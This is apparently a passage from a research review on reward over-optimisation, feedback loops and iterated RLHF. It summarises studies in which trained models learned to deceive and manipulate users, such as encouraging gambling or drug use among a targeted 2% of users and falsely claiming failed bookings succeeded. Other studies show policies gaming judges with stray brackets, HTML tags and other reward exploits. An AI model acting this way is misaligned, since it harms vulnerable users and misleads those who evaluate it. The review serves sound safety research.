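*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes an experiment that is harder to classify, in which the model learned to manipulate the users who rated it. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training. In each iteration, the model held a new batch of conversations with simulated users, and a language model playing the user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model on both using KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, and repeated the cycle until the ratings levelled off.

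They built four settings with about 128,000 opening prompts:

| Setting | What the user wanted | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | A ticket or reservation, when the booking tool had failed out of the user's sight | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Guidance on whether to try something risky | To leave out the risks |
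| Politics | An opinion on a contested issue | To agree, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few iterations. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only a minority of users "gameable", meaning that they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from notes about their character and encouraged their habits, while still giving most other users appropriate advice.

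Gameable users can affect training even if they are only 2% of users. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 2.88 points, but encouraging only the gameable users would raise it by 0.06. That gain is tiny, but no other part of the reward opposes it. The selection rule may also have contributed, because it took positive examples from the top sixteenth of conversations, or about 6%. If gameable users gave the highest ratings, they could supply nearly a third of those examples.

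The model also learned to target gameable users from a cue unrelated to gullibility. In one version, half the users were gameable and could be told apart from the rest only by their favourite colour, and the model learned to target those who liked red. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to infer the user's type from the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

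The simulated users rated replies according to fixed instructions, which differed between gameable users and the rest, and no user remembered earlier conversations. In three of the settings, the model could get high ratings without changing the user's mind, because therapy users already wanted approval, political users already wanted agreement, and booking users couldn't see that the tool had failed. The advice setting was the only one where the model's reply influenced what the user did next, and through that the later ratings in the same conversation. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because they think the model exploits a flaw in the user's reward rather than changing the reward, though they accept that the mathematics can be written either way.

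The repeated iterations don't create a closed loop either, because each batch was new and the judge never changed, as in the three-iteration length experiment. The result is over-optimisation of a fixed proxy, some of whose errors come from particular people.

With 2% of users gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so these benchmarks were of little use as a warning. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations helped in some settings, but this filter was also a fixed judge that made errors. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking.

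These results date from 2024. The largest model tested was the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and all the users were simulated, by GPT-4o-mini in the advice setting and by Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the other three. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants and hold its own conversations with four chatbots. It ranked the chatbots in the right order overall, but it chose the same favourite as the real person only 32% of the time. Chance would give 25%, and people's own rankings and ratings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. This is a reason for caution about the 2024 results, because targeting depends on how particular individuals respond, and simulated users are least reliable at reproducing that.

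No one appears to have directly replicated the finding with real users, and deliberately training a chatbot on the approval of people with addictions would be hard to justify. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) later reported misalignment in models competing for audiences. Both results make the finding more plausible, but neither study tested whether a model would single out a small group of real people.

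### When taste follows the model

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* extends the theory of curated retraining to people whose standards change from round to round. Each kind of answer x has a list of features φ(x), and a vector wₜ describes people's average taste in round t. The reward, ⟨wₜ, φ(x)⟩, measures how well the two match and lies between −1 and 1. Selection and retraining work as in the model of Ferbach and colleagues, except that the reward is multiplied by τ, which measures how decisively people choose among the K answers they see.

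Taste then moves towards whatever the new model produces:

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β)wₜ + β · (average features of the new model's outputs).

Here β is the speed of drift, not the strength of a KL penalty. After t rounds, people's original taste has weight (1 − β)ᵗ, and the models they have used since account for the rest. The reward therefore depends on earlier policies, as the definition of a closed loop requires.

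Drift can change which behaviour dominates. Suppose a model pads 80% of its answers, but people slightly prefer concise ones (by 0.1 on the reward scale). Suppose also that padded and concise answers share no features, τ is 1, and people choose among very many candidates.

| Round | Padded answers (fixed taste) | Padded answers (β = 0.1) | Reward advantage of padding (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
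| 0 | 80% | 80% | −0.10 |
| 2 | 77% | 78% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 71% | 82% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 60% | 95% | 0.44 |
| 20 | 35% | Over 99.9% | 0.77 or more |

If people's taste stays fixed, concise answers overtake padded ones in round 14 and eventually dominate. If their taste drifts, they get used to padding before selection has removed much of it, and they prefer it by round 2. A developer who looked only at their ratings would conclude that the model was serving them increasingly well.

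The researchers prove that if training uses only people's picks, every kind of answer has its own equilibrium, in which the model writes only that kind and people's taste has shifted to match it. They describe this as lock-in by whichever kind has an initial advantage, but their convergence theorem covers only states already close to such an equilibrium. If the kinds of answer share no features, the theorem applies only when the winning kind starts with more than 87.5% of outputs, or more than 95% if people also choose between pairs with τ = 1. The padding example starts outside that range, so its outcome comes from calculating the rounds one by one.

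Under a second theorem, enough outside data gives the system a single equilibrium, which it reaches from any starting point. This guarantee is very conservative. At τ = 1, it applies only if people's picks make up less than 0.3% of the training data. At τ = 5, the value in the main experiments, the limit is about one part in ten billion.

In those experiments, an image generator was trained for 20 rounds on pictures selected from its own output. When the simulated people initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of the images in each training set were real, all 10 classes kept close to equal shares with either initial preference.

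The runs are a weak test of drift, however, because the original taste favoured the winning class from the beginning and, with β = 0.01, still had 82% of the weight after 20 rounds. Selection with a fixed taste would have produced the same winner. Changing the drift rate mainly changed how quickly taste moved, and lock-in occurred either way. A more informative run would start with the model favouring one class and the users another, as in the padding example.

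This model also assumes that people's preferences always drift towards what they see more of. Users who grow tired of a habit, as some did with ChatGPT's overfamiliar manner, would drift the other way, and their ratings could then correct the habit.

### Changes in who gives the ratings

An average rating can shift even if no individual's standards do. Suppose a share s of a chatbot's users are Democrats and the rest are Republicans. The average reward for an answer is then

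s · r_D + (1 − s) · r_R,

where r_D and r_R are the two groups' fixed ratings. If the chatbot's earlier answers attract one group and put off the other, s depends on earlier policies, and so does the reward. This is a closed loop through the make-up of the audience.

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) examined the parts of this feedback loop separately. They drew on an earlier experiment in which people's choice of chatbot followed their politics, with Grok appealing more to Republicans and Claude more to Democrats. Most people (71%) also went back to a model they had favoured before. The researchers then fine-tuned pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, with one model's feedback coming from a 90% Democratic audience and the other's from a 90% Republican audience. On 160 new survey questions that divide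 the parties, the paired models gave different answers 12% of the time for Mistral-7B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 41% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. On average, the differences leaned in the expected political direction in all five runs of each model.

Some of that divergence could be training noise, because no pair of models was trained on the same mix of feedback for comparison. A smaller test suggests that noise is a minor part. Two versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter model disagreed on 32% of questions when they learned from separate audiences, compared with 4% when both learned from the whole population. This test had only one run per condition. The 90% audiences were a deliberate stress test, and Törnberg and colleagues tested the full loop, in which a model's answers also affect its audience, only in a simulation.

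### Do people's standards shift?

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that their raters' ratings drifted, and Bai and colleagues suspected something similar, but neither group measured it. Recent work has measured several related changes in people who use language models.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory in which a chatbot learns from its users' opinions and repeats them. The users mistake this for independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice. Let M be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the chatbot gives each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives the chatbot's. If M · λ₁ · λ₂ exceeds 1, the group never converges on the truth, however much evidence its members collect. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are slightly above 0.1. Users might trust a chatbot less if they knew how many people's opinions it was repeating,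 and checking facts elsewhere would also work against lock-in.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of this in a year of conversations from about 167,000 users of a site offering access to ChatGPT. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could test. Over the whole year, however, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

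Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and don't know why the drops in variety occurred. People may have brought different tasks to the new versions. The data cover what users wrote about, not how they judged answers, so a drop in variety wouldn't show that users would now rate the same answer differently.

Experiments that randomly assign people to a chatbot give better evidence of cause. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then assigned them to one or the other regardless of their answer. Five minutes with an AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had wanted a human. In a 28-day study with 981 participants, conducted with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from people, but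 only when the conversations became personal.

Using a model can therefore change whom people want to talk to. This is a different effect from changing which of two answers they prefer, since someone may return to a chatbot more often and still dislike flattery as much as before.

Two other studies followed people over time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people sought advice from a Google DeepMind chatbot on five consecutive days. Several changes in how they interacted with it came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalisation, which suggests that a model can affect people without adapting to them individually. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect in its title from a three-week study. In a separate part of that project, people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and chose one to continue with.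 Offering this choice before and after three weeks of use would come close to measuring drift in the standards that matter for training.

The longest comparison suggests that people's preferences about AI behaviour stayed stable as they used language models more. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Kirk and colleagues' returning participants who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. The researchers showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Just under half edited the text, mostly in small ways. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% to 50%.

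This is evidence against a large shift in what people say they want, though seeing their old statements may have encouraged them to agree with them. It is weaker evidence about ratings, since people can ask for honesty and still give flattering answers high scores. The 2023 dataset contains more than 68,000 scores for specific answers, so asking the same people to score some of those answers again would directly test whether their standards have changed.

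## Retraining the reward model on new outputs

If raters' standards are stable, developers can correct an outdated reward model by refitting it to raters' comparisons of the policy's latest answers. They then train the policy again with the updated reward model. Researchers call this iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (iterated RLHF), and it is the standard remedy for over-optimising a fixed proxy.

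Retraining the reward model on new outputs also creates a closed loop, because the policy's answers shape the reward model's next training set. This is the usual remedy for over-optimisation, so not every loop is a fault. It is more useful to distinguish loops by how the policy affects its later reward, which it can do by changing which answers the judge sees or by changing the judge's verdicts on them. Iterated RLHF relies on the policy changing which answers the judge sees, and is safest when the policy does not influence the verdicts.

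### How fresh labels correct an error

Suppose a reward model overrates padding because its training data contained few padded answers. The policy learns to pad half its answers. If developers now pair its answers at random, about half the pairs contain one padded answer and one concise one. Raters prefer the concise answer in 70% of these pairs. A reward model that fits those choices scores the concise answer higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. These comparisons exist because the policy learned to pad. If it had not, the new labels would have left the error in place, and a later policy could have exploited it.

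This works because the raters would give the same verdict on the same two answers whatever the policy had written before. The loop gives the reward model more data about padding without changing what the raters think of it.

Correction also depends on variety in the policy's answers. If a share s of them are padded, 2s(1 − s) of the pairs are mixed, with one padded answer and one concise one. Out of 1,000 comparisons, about 500 are mixed when half the answers are padded, but only about 20 when 99% are. If the policy pads every answer, raters only compare padded answers with each other, and their choices provide little information about whether they would have preferred a concise one. A flaw may therefore be harder to correct if developers wait until it is universal than if they collect labels while it is still spreading.

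### When fresh labels make things worse

If raters come to prefer what the model produces, new labels can introduce an error that the old reward model did not have. Suppose that after months of reading padded answers, the same raters choose the concise answer in only 40% of pairs with one padded and one concise answer. The refitted reward model now scores the padded answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This is amplification, because the model's padding has increased the reward for padding.

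A judge can also fail without changing. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, answer school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning. Zhou then had the model judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained it to prefer those it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control run that instead rewarded answers matching the correct one, accuracy rose slightly and acceptance stayed in line with it.

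Most of the inflation didn't require the judge to change, even though the policy and the judge were the same model. Zhou also kept a frozen copy of the original judge, and the share of wrong answers that this copy accepted rose from 65% to 89%. Training had produced wrong answers that exploited weaknesses the judge had from the start. This is largely over-optimisation of a fixed proxy rather than an effect of the loop between policy and judge, so collecting new verdicts from the same judge would only repeat its mistakes.

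Judges from other model families shared many of these weaknesses. When Zhou required models from three families to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review cut its acceptance of wrong answers to 1%, compared with 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. A different model is therefore not an independent judge if the answer under review can still sway its verdict.

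An independent judge can end up promoting a trait it doesn't favour. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied a model whose better answers also tended to contain an irrelevant trait. When two answers were otherwise similar, the judge usually preferred the one without the trait. But when the judge compared the model's own answers, the one with the trait was usually better in other ways, so the judge chose it. Because the comparisons recorded which answer won but not why, the reward model learned to favour the trait along with the quality.

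The trait continued to spread in the second and third rounds, spread more slowly in the fourth, and largely disappeared only in the fifth, and removing it lowered answer quality. Hahm and colleagues had deliberately built the link between trait and quality into their model, so the experiment doesn't establish how often such links arise in ordinary training. It does show a gap in iterated RLHF. The comparisons come from the policy's own answers, so if two features always occur together in those answers, no number of accurate verdicts can separate them. Developers would need pairs that differ in the trait but are otherwise alike.

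### The predicted gain from several rounds

Gao and colleagues used their law for a single round of reinforcement learning to predict what repeated rounds would achieve. Suppose training covers a total distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, in k equal rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each. One round covers d/k and raises gold reward by

(d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)).

Adding up k such rounds gives

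R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

Compared with a single round over the same distance, the gain is b·d·log k.

The derivation assumes that a and b stay constant from round to round, and that distances add, so two rounds of length 3 take the policy a distance of 6 from where it began. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on their observation that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

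With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the values used earlier for a single round, the formula gives these results:

| Plan | Total distance d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| One round, stopped at its peak | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Four rounds over the same total distance | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Four rounds, each stopped at its own peak | 17.9 | 7.2 |
| One round over the longer distance | 17.9 | −2.8 |

Each round starts where the last one ended and, if stopped at its own peak, adds another 1.8 to the gold reward, so four rounds reach four times the peak of a single round. If the policy moved the same distance with one frozen reward model, it would end up worse than it started.

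The quadrupling depends entirely on the first assumption, that a and b stay the same in every round. If distances did not add, the four rounds would end at a total distance other than 17.9, but each would still contribute 1.8. In practice, a and b probably change. A policy that has already improved has less left to gain, as with the larger of Gao and colleagues' two policies. But a reward model trained on several rounds of labels may be more robust than the first one, which would lower b and raise the later peaks.

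The formula also can't hold for very large k. Because log k has no upper limit, the formula predicts that developers could reach any reward over a fixed distance by refitting the reward model often enough. The single-round law has an infinite slope at zero distance, so shorter rounds make the prediction depend more on the curve near zero, where the law is least believable. Gao and colleagues expected the law to fail below some minimum distance per round, but did not determine that distance.

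### Errors that more rounds leave in place

The number of rounds appears in the formula only beside b. The errors that b represents arise when the policy moves outside the range of the reward model's training data. New labels reduce these errors because each batch of comparisons extends that range to include the policy's latest answers.

The term a·d is the same for any k. In Gao and colleagues' interpretation, it includes the loss from regressional effects, which come from noise. A new reward model has new random errors, and the policy selects for those instead. If noise halves the rate at which gold reward rises in the first round, it also halves the rate in the fourth. Causal effects should behave similarly. A reward model that rewards length because informative answers tend to be long will still do so if the new answers follow the same pattern. Collecting more labels per round, or pooling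 labels across rounds, could reduce the noise, but the formula leaves out this effect of more data because it treats the coefficient a as fixed.

The formula does not account for errors in the labels themselves. Its gold reward is the labelling model's score, so if that model scored flattery highly, each round would train the reward model to reward flattery more accurately, and the measured gold reward would rise. Iterated RLHF with human raters can likewise, at best, match the raters' judgements closely.

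### Four rounds in practice

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the repeated rounds that Gao and colleagues had only described algebraically. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter instruction-following model. A 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced human raters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, the researchers trained a new proxy, and the policy trained against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every design with eight random seeds and one with four.

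The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank from round to round. In the first round, gold reward collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances in every design that restarted training from the original policy. The gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. At high KL divergence, the distributions of proxy and gold rewards still moved apart in every round, even where their averages were close.

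Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round, pooling also gave the reward model four times as many comparisons as it had in the first, so the improvement could come from the amount of data rather than its freshness. The version that discarded all old labels is a better test of freshness, because its reward model always learned from one round's labels. Its fourth-round policy still clearly outperformed its first-round policy, so recent answers seem to be more useful than the original policy's answers for a given number of labels. To measure how much freshness adds to a large pool, Wolf and colleagues would have had to compare the pool with an equally large set of labels on the original policy's answers.

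They also tried combining the reward models from different rounds instead of combining the data. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the models' scores or weights did about as well as using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to pooling the labels by the fourth round.

The most reliable method was to restart each round from the original policy and train it against the improved reward model. When each round instead continued from the last policy, training over-optimised again in the second round, and average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs after such long training. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement but never caught up with a full restart,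 and it could not recover the seeds that had over-optimised most.

These results support the general idea behind the k-round formula but don't test its numerical predictions. The formula describes a policy that continues training from one round to the next and stops near the peak each time. In this experiment, the policies that carried over between rounds trained for 6,000 steps in every round, often well past the peak. The policies that restarted each round could not build on earlier gains, so they improved only because the reward model did. A direct test would continue from the best checkpoint of each round, which a developer could identify by collecting fresh labels during training.

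Wolf and colleagues also explain why repeated rounds of retraining may not converge. In performative prediction, a reward model is stable if training a policy against it, labelling that policy's answers and refitting produces the same reward model. The convergence guarantee of Perdomo and colleagues requires that a small change in the model's parameters shift the data only slightly. Reinforcement learning can break this condition, because a small change in reward can produce a very different policy. With the KL coefficient of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used, raising an answer's score by 0.001 multiplies its probability relative to other answers by about 22,000 under the optimal policy. Real runs stop far short of that optimum, but the theory does not rule out one exploit replacing another indefinitely.

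### Checking predictions against real experiments

A more recent study makes the comparison with an equal number of older labels. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. Testing a proposal means training a model with it. The researchers estimate that a typical reinforcement learning run would need 25,600 such tests, costing more than $16 million for models with about 486 million parameters.

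The LM2LM method replaces most experiments with predictions. A language model, GPT-6-sol, reads a set of records from real experiments and predicts how much a proposal will help. The reward is this prediction, adjusted for repetition and variety. The researchers updated the records, but not the predictor's weights, after steps 16, 40 and 64 of a 96-step run. Each time, they took the current policy's proposals that the predictor rated most highly, ran the experiments, and added the results. The number of records grew from 100 to 200 across the three updates.

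To check the reward, Lin and colleagues had the policy write four proposals for each of 60 test cases and ran all of them. A proposal's advantage is its reward minus the average of its group of four, and reinforcement learning makes proposals with a positive advantage more likely. The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity between predicted and real advantages, which, much like a correlation, is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relation and −1 for complete reversal.

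In an extended run with the original 100 records, the similarity fell from 0.69 at step 16 to −0.42 at step 128. The reward was a good guide at first, but by the end it pointed, on balance, in the wrong direction. With updated records, the similarity stayed between 0.50 and 0.71.

The two runs produced different policies, so Lin and colleagues scored the same proposals with both the latest and the original records. This ruled out the possibility that one policy's proposals were just harder to judge. At step 128, the predictor ordered 61% of pairs correctly with the latest records and 44% with the original ones, where guessing would give 50%.

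In one case, a flawed proposal lost its high predicted reward because the policy had started to favour it. The proposal changed how many tokens a family of models called NanoChat processed in each training update. The original records included no test of this change, and the predictor gave it a reward of between 0.7 and 1.25, when its real reward was about −1.46. With fixed records, its share of NanoChat proposals rose from about 30% to 79% by step 64. In the run with updates, the policy proposed it so often that seven versions were among the first experiments, and five of them made the model worse. The predicted reward then dropped to −1.66, and the proposal's share fell to 8%.

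Updating the records did not guarantee good proposals. On NanoChat, it removed a serious error, and the resulting policy did much less harm at step 96 than the one trained with fixed records, but its proposals still made models slightly worse on average.

### Which outputs to label

Lin and colleagues also compared three ways of allocating the same 200 experiments. The gains below are improvements in how well the resulting models predict text, measured in thousandths of a bit per byte and averaged over the 60 test cases.

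| Records added to the first 100 | Average gain |
|---|---|
| 100 of the policy's top-rated proposals, in three batches | 17.06 |
| 100 random records, fixed before training | 14.76 |
| 100 of the policy's proposals chosen at random, in three batches | 10.84 |

The first two rows give the comparison missing from Wolf and colleagues' work. For the same number of experiments, testing the candidates the current policy favoured worked better than using a larger fixed set, but the fixed set achieved most of the same gain. Much of the benefit of refreshing a reward may therefore come simply from having more data.

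The third row is more surprising because random proposals from the current policy, though just as fresh as the top-rated ones, led to a worse result than records collected in advance. One reason is that random selection can miss the errors training is about to reinforce. Its first batch included no test of the NanoChat change, so the predictor kept rewarding that change until the second batch. The change's share of NanoChat proposals peaked at 80% soon afterwards, compared with 45% under top-rated selection.

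The other reason is that a single accurate result can mislead. The first random batch included a change to a model in the OLMo family that happened to improve the one case the researchers tested it on. The predictor began to reward similar changes, which eventually made up 53% of proposals on the OLMo test cases, although they did harm there on average. The original result was real and came from an experiment independent of the policy, but it was unrepresentative. Testing each popular proposal in several settings would reduce this risk.

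The ranking in the table is less certain than the decline with fixed records. Lin and colleagues' error bars for prediction quality reflect differences between test cases, not between repeated training runs, and a few lucky or unlucky records could change a run's outcome. The fixed-record version also contains a feedback loop. In all versions, later training prompts included the policy's earlier proposals and their predicted results, so an overrated idea could return as apparent evidence. Scoring identical proposals with old and new records avoids this problem, so it is the best evidence that the updates themselves improved the reward.

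### Training the policy and reward model together

Some methods update the reward model throughout the policy's training instead of in separate rounds. Whether this corrects errors depends on where the reward model's training signal comes from.

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a rule-based checker to label new training data for the reward model, which scored solutions to mathematics problems by comparing them with reference answers. At each step, the policy trained on the reward model's scores, and the reward model then trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions. The right solution came from the policy, and the checker had confirmed its answer. Another language model produced the wrong one by altering the right solution until the checker rejected it. The checker's strictness suits this purpose, since 96% of the solutions it accepted on a benchmark were correct, although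 it recognised only 63% of all correct solutions.

A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model began with an average accuracy of about 55% on five mathematics tests. Its accuracy fell to 29% when the reward model was frozen and rose to 58.0% with joint training. (The paper gives 38.91% for the frozen reward model, but the five scores it lists average 29%.) A 1-billion-parameter Llama model began at 38.5%, and its accuracy fell to 24.8% with a frozen reward model and rose to 42.7% with joint training.

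With the checker alone as the reward, Qwen scored 57.5% and Llama 42.2%. Joint training prevented a collapse but scored only about half a point higher than the checker alone. Hong and colleagues also did not try updating the reward model on stored solutions, so part of the benefit may come from extra training on reliable labels rather than from training on the policy's latest outputs.

The reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark was 89.4% before joint training and stayed around 89.7% during it. The frozen version was almost as accurate on this benchmark, yet the policy trained on it collapsed. Raychev and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on a fixed set of examples poorly predicted how well a reward would withstand optimisation.

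*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACE, a method that uses no outside labels. One model both answers prompts and writes the rubrics, or lists of criteria, that a frozen judge uses to score the answers. When a rubric gives varied answers nearly equal scores, RACE stores the highest- and lowest-scoring ones and later trains the model to write rubrics that separate their scores more widely.

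The new rubric earns reward only if it widens the gap between the two answers' scores in the same direction as before. Suppose the old rubric gave a padded answer 0.62 and a concise one 0.60. A new rubric that puts the padded answer 0.05 ahead earns the maximum reward of 1, and one that puts the concise answer 0.05 ahead earns the minimum of −1. If the padded answer was worse, this training reinforces the mistake. When the old scores are exactly equal, a tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as better, so the model can earn reward for favouring an answer that was chosen arbitrarily.

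RACE still had the highest average score of the methods that Chen and colleagues compared, and its rubrics were better than those of the strongest rival with a fixed update schedule on two benchmarks for judges. As with majority votes, strengthening an existing ranking helps when the ranking is usually right. The frozen judge also limits how far the standards can move, because the model can change the criteria but not the judge that applies them. But the rubric's reward doesn't favour overturning a wrong ranking, so any correction has to come from the judge or from what the model has already learned about good answers.

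## Which remedies work on which failure

Each remedy, including retraining the reward model, acts on a particular part of training. A KL penalty limits the policy's distance from a reference model. Combining several reward models makes the proxy more accurate. Freezing the reward stops the policy's outputs from affecting its later rewards, and filtering recycled answers reduces their effect on its later training data. A remedy can work as intended and still not address the cause of the drift. For example, replacing a reward model that favours goblins would not remove them from an existing fine-tuning set, nor would cleaning that set correct the reward.

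Researchers have tested these remedies mostly against a fixed proxy, so the evidence there is much stronger than for closed loops.

### Keeping the policy near its starting point

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training a policy several times with different penalty strengths and plotting gold reward against KL divergence. All the runs followed the same curve. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a lower KL divergence, but gold reward at any given divergence was no higher than without a penalty, so the effect was like stopping early. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues warned that the result might depend heavily on their training settings.

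Stopping early can still help a lot. In the earlier example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, a penalty that makes the run settle anywhere between 10 and 40 nats preserves more than 90% of the best possible gain. The benefit of stopping early may explain a result that seems to contradict Gao and colleagues. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. The paper compared penalty strengths, not policies at the same KL distance, so early stopping could produce the same improvement.

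How much the penalty helps depends on how easily the policy can exploit the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows this with models trained on school mathematics problems. When a small language model judged the answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5% accuracy to 1.9% without the penalty and rose to 55.5% with it. Without the penalty, policies learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and HTML tags. When a rule checked the answers instead, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy reached 52.1% accuracy without the penalty but only 44.2% with it.

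Ackermann and colleagues propose penalising the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the expected reward changes as the model's weights change. They reason that a reward model's errors often form narrow peaks, where a slight change to an answer greatly changes its score. Training that avoids steep regions should therefore avoid many of these errors without holding the policy near its starting point. This method did better than the KL penalty in both experiments above, reaching 67.8% with the judge and 56.2% with the rule. It offers less protection against broad errors. If a reward model overrates long answers of every kind, its scores may be flat across those answers and still too high.

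Other recent tests are less favourable to the KL penalty. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against judges that gave a score without writing out their reasoning. Every policy ended up severely over-optimised, as measured by a much larger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. Larger training judges delayed the over-optimisation, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

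A KL penalty can also preserve the base model's bad behaviour. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies rewards that accept both honest solutions and exploits. In one setting, training without a strong penalty made exploits rarer than in the base model. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty pulled the policy back towards the base model's mixture of honest solutions and exploits.

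Some developers now leave out the KL penalty when they can check answers directly. The training system *DAPO* (2025), for example, has no KL term and gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues more generally against relying on the penalty, because training still maximises the same faulty proxy, only over policies close to the reference.

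### When a small distance is enough to do harm

A KL limit works best when a policy has to move far from the reference policy to gain much from the reward's errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that this condition fails when the proxy reward has a heavy tail, because some policies then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose the chance that the reference model's answer scores above t on the proxy is 1/t³. A new policy behaves like the reference 99% of the time and otherwise gives answers that score above 1,000. Its average proxy reward is about 15 higher than the reference's, but its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers scoring above 100,000 once in 10,000 times, the average still rises by about 15, but the divergence falls to 0.0024 nats. If the proxy reward had a light tail, with a chance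 of e^(−t) of scoring above t, either policy would raise the average by only 10 and have a divergence of about 10 nats.

These policies are no better than the reference on nearly all prompts, so almost none of the extra reward reflects better quality. The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. The more hopeful result, that quality keeps growing when errors are light-tailed and independent, also holds as developers loosen a KL penalty.

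Besides sampling ordinary answers, Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of tokens that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would overrate. The highest-scoring string they found scored about 1.9 more than the chat model's average answer, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A model that used the string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model, and its average reward would be only 0.02 higher. This suggests the failure is not an immediate danger for that reward model, though a stronger search might find worse strings.

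Capping the reward rules out the extreme scores that the theorem requires. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, a lower cap had much the same effect as a stronger KL penalty. But a cap can introduce its own error when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent whose reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, so that a ruinous loss is penalised no more than a large one.

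### Combining several reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that the models make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and uncertainty-weighted scoring, which subtracts λ times the variance between the models' scores from the mean.

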